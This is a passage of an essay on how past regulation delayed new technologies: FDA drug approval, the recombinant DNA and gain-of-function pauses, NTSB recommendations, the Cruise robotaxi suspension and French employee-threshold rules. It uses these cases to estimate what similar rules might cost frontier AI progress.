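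The direct delay was easier to see. By the same researchers' rough figures, the FDA took an average of seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that between 1962 and 1971 almost four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the US. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first.

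This "drug lag" was still 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87, according to an update, *The drug lag*. Varol, Costa-Font and McGuire (2010), in *Do International Launch Strategies of Pharmaceutical Corporations Respond to Changes*, attribute the closing of the gap to a 1984 law that extended patents. But their comparison groups together all drugs first launched between 1984 and 1995, a period that also includes a 1992 law under which companies paid the FDA fees and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. By 2022 new drugs usually reached America first, with Japan getting them about three quarters later on average and Germany about four, according to Mulcahy, in *Comparing New Prescription Drug Availability and Launch Timing*.

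The FDA kept its power to refuse a drug throughout, so a regulator can become much faster without losing formal authority. However, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the last two months before its deadlines, as the Harvard News Office (2008) reported. These drugs were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at a steadier pace.

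The 1962 amendments delayed the discovery of drugs as well as their sale, because companies needed the FDA's permission to give a drug to patients and couldn't find out whether it worked any other way. Companies also earned nothing from a drug until it was approved.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, before anything had gone wrong. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread. In July he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They could not enforce the request, but there are no well-known cases of anyone defying it.

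The full moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants. A university that broke them could lose its funding. Some experiments started at least two years late because they had to wait for specially weakened bacteria or high-security laboratories. NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

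In the race to make human insulin, the guidelines hindered one team but barely restricted the method that succeeded. Genentech, a start-up that didn't depend on NIH grants, built the insulin gene from chemicals and so avoided the strict rules for human DNA. It announced its success in September 1978. That same month, a Harvard team that wanted to use natural human DNA had to travel to a military laboratory in England to find strong enough containment, and its experiment failed because of contamination.

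Historians disagree about whether the moratorium slowed genetic engineering overall. It clearly postponed some experiments, but Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and passed none, partly because scientists could point to working guidelines. If the alternative was a law as demanding as the drug amendments, the voluntary pause may have saved the field time overall.

The US government started the second pause as a funder of the research. In 2011 two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, and flu researchers responded with a voluntary moratorium on such work. They planned it for 60 days, but it lasted a year. Then, in 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might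 make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

NIH lifted this pause in December 2017, after 38 months, once the government had a procedure for reviewing such projects. Its director, Francis Collins, said the pause had stopped 21 projects but 10 of them had later received exceptions. Nobody has a good estimate of what the others would have discovered. Opponents of the pause thought it held up work on vaccines and on spotting dangerous viruses early, while supporters doubted that these experiments contributed much to either.

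The funding pause was more than five times as long as the 1974 moratorium, but it did not cover foreign laboratories without American funding. Berg's request reached nearly everyone in a small field whose members knew one another and expected to resume soon. AI labs that paused in 2026 could not count on their rivals to do the same. A condition on government funding would also do little to restrain a frontier lab, which gets its money from investors and customers.

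### A board that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but recipients accept most of its recommendations. The acceptance rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). The rate varies so little that each year's figure probably covers all recommendations up to that date. The NTSB had made more than 14,900 recommendations by about 2019, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*.

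Regulators can take years to adopt safety recommendations. *Aviation Safety*, a 1996 report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, examined important recommendations that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had received between 1990 and 1994 from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and two other watchdogs. By October 1995 the FAA had carried out 64% of them. The recommendations can also be slow to arrive. GAO later testified that the NTSB routinely took more than two years to complete a major investigation. GAO also reported that the NTSB later replaced its paper files with an automated system, which let it reply about three months faster to agencies that had proposed a way to carry out a recommendation.

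Some of the board's recommendations take decades to carry out. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began urging railways to adopt systems that brake automatically when a driver misses a signal. Congress required them in 2008, a few weeks after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by journalists at Indiana University, found that aviation recommendations had also been left pending for years because of costs and competing priorities.

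The board's advice is influential largely because other agencies can make it compulsory. The FAA can order every airline to repair a part, and the Transportation Department must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. Any refusal is public, and officials will have to explain it if the same fault causes another crash. The board is also separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions.

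When an aircraft must be grounded quickly, the FAA acts first. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's new 787 in the US after two batteries overheated and one of them caught fire. Boeing redesigned the battery installation, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in April. The NTSB published its final report on the fire in December 2014, about 20 months after flights were allowed to resume. The FAA's order caused the three-month interruption, while the NTSB's report was useful for preventing similar faults. Like the NTSB, an AI testing institute cannot order a product out of use, but it has no equivalent of the FAA alongside it that can.

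### Cruise and its competitors

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate its cars without a human driver. The department judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting information about their safety. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

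The order applied only in California, but Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the US two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In spring 2024 it put cars back on the road in Phoenix with human drivers, but it never resumed driverless rides in San Francisco. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the technology into driver assistance for ordinary cars.

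The suspension probably hastened this decision, but it wasn't the only cause. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing around $2 billion a year, and it had lost the trust of officials and the public through its handling of the crash. A company with steadier finances and a more candid first report might have had its permits back within a year.

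Meanwhile Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Its paid rides across all cities rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 150,000 by the end of October. So although the suspension ended Cruise's driverless service, it had little visible effect on when the public could ride in a driverless taxi. Without the suspension, Waymo might have expanded faster under pressure from a strong rival, or it might have attracted fewer customers if Cruise had caused more accidents.

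### French companies with 49 employees

These cases all followed unusual events, but Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied an ordinary, permanent rule in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). In France, many labour regulations apply once a company has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and so less reason to pursue an invention that might make it grow.

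The three economists looked for this effect in tax records and patents for French companies. Larger companies are generally more likely to patent, but the share that patent drops sharply just below 50 employees. Less inventive companies might simply gather there, so the economists also studied periods when foreign demand for a company's products rose for reasons outside its control. Companies usually responded with more patents, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

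They then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In the model, the regulations act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4%. Nearly all of the lost innovation is incremental. A company that expects to cross the threshold anyway has more reason to try for a large breakthrough that justifies the cost.

If frontier AI progress fell by the same 5.4%, labs would lose about 20 days of progress a year. This is only an illustration, because frontier labs have far more than 50 employees and compete for much larger rewards. The French study is more relevant to companies approaching an AI law's threshold, such as the $500 million in revenue above which most of California's SB 53 applies. A developer just below that threshold might delay growth, but the leading labs passed it long ago. They may also be working on the kind of large advance that the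 French rules hardly affected.

### Comparing these cases with frontier AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, involves few companies and large, visible equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could inspect every reactor in the country, and a utility could not hide one or move it abroad. Big data centres are nearly as conspicuous, so a government could check the largest training runs of a handful of labs. Recombinant DNA research was harder to police because many ordinary laboratories could do the experiments. Research on better algorithms would be similarly hard to police, since much of it needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

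Covering every company also matters more when there are few of them. The NRC's new requirements applied to every American utility, so none could take advantage of another's delay, whereas Waymo could keep expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road. But the NRC's rules didn't apply abroad. France continued to build reactors through the 1980s, and its costs rose much less than America's.

AI develops much faster than any of these technologies, so a delay of the same length would hold back more progress. The extra 20 months that the FDA took to approve drugs in the late 1960s would equal about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its recent trend. But an investigation as slow as the NTSB's would end long after the model that caused the accident was out of date.

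But fast development also protects labs from rule changes partway through a project, which seem to have hurt nuclear builders most. Reactors took so many years to build that new rules regularly arrived during construction. A training run lasts a few months, so a lab can usually finish the current model under the old rules and apply the new ones to the next. Data centres take longer to build, so they are more exposed to rule changes.

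Drug approval is the closest precedent for a law that requires permission before release, but applying its numbers directly to AI would be misleading. An unapproved drug is almost useless to its maker, while an unreleased model can be useful to the lab that built it, and the lab can test it without the public's help. To slow AI research as the 1962 amendments slowed drug research, a law would have to cover internal use, just as the FDA's authority covered clinical trials.

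AI models are also easier to copy than a robotaxi service. To replace Cruise's service, a competitor would have needed its own cars, depots and licence, so suspending Cruise's permits took the service off the road. A rival AI lab can train its own model on a released model's answers within weeks, and if the weights have been published, people can keep running the model on their own computers whatever a regulator orders the original lab to do.
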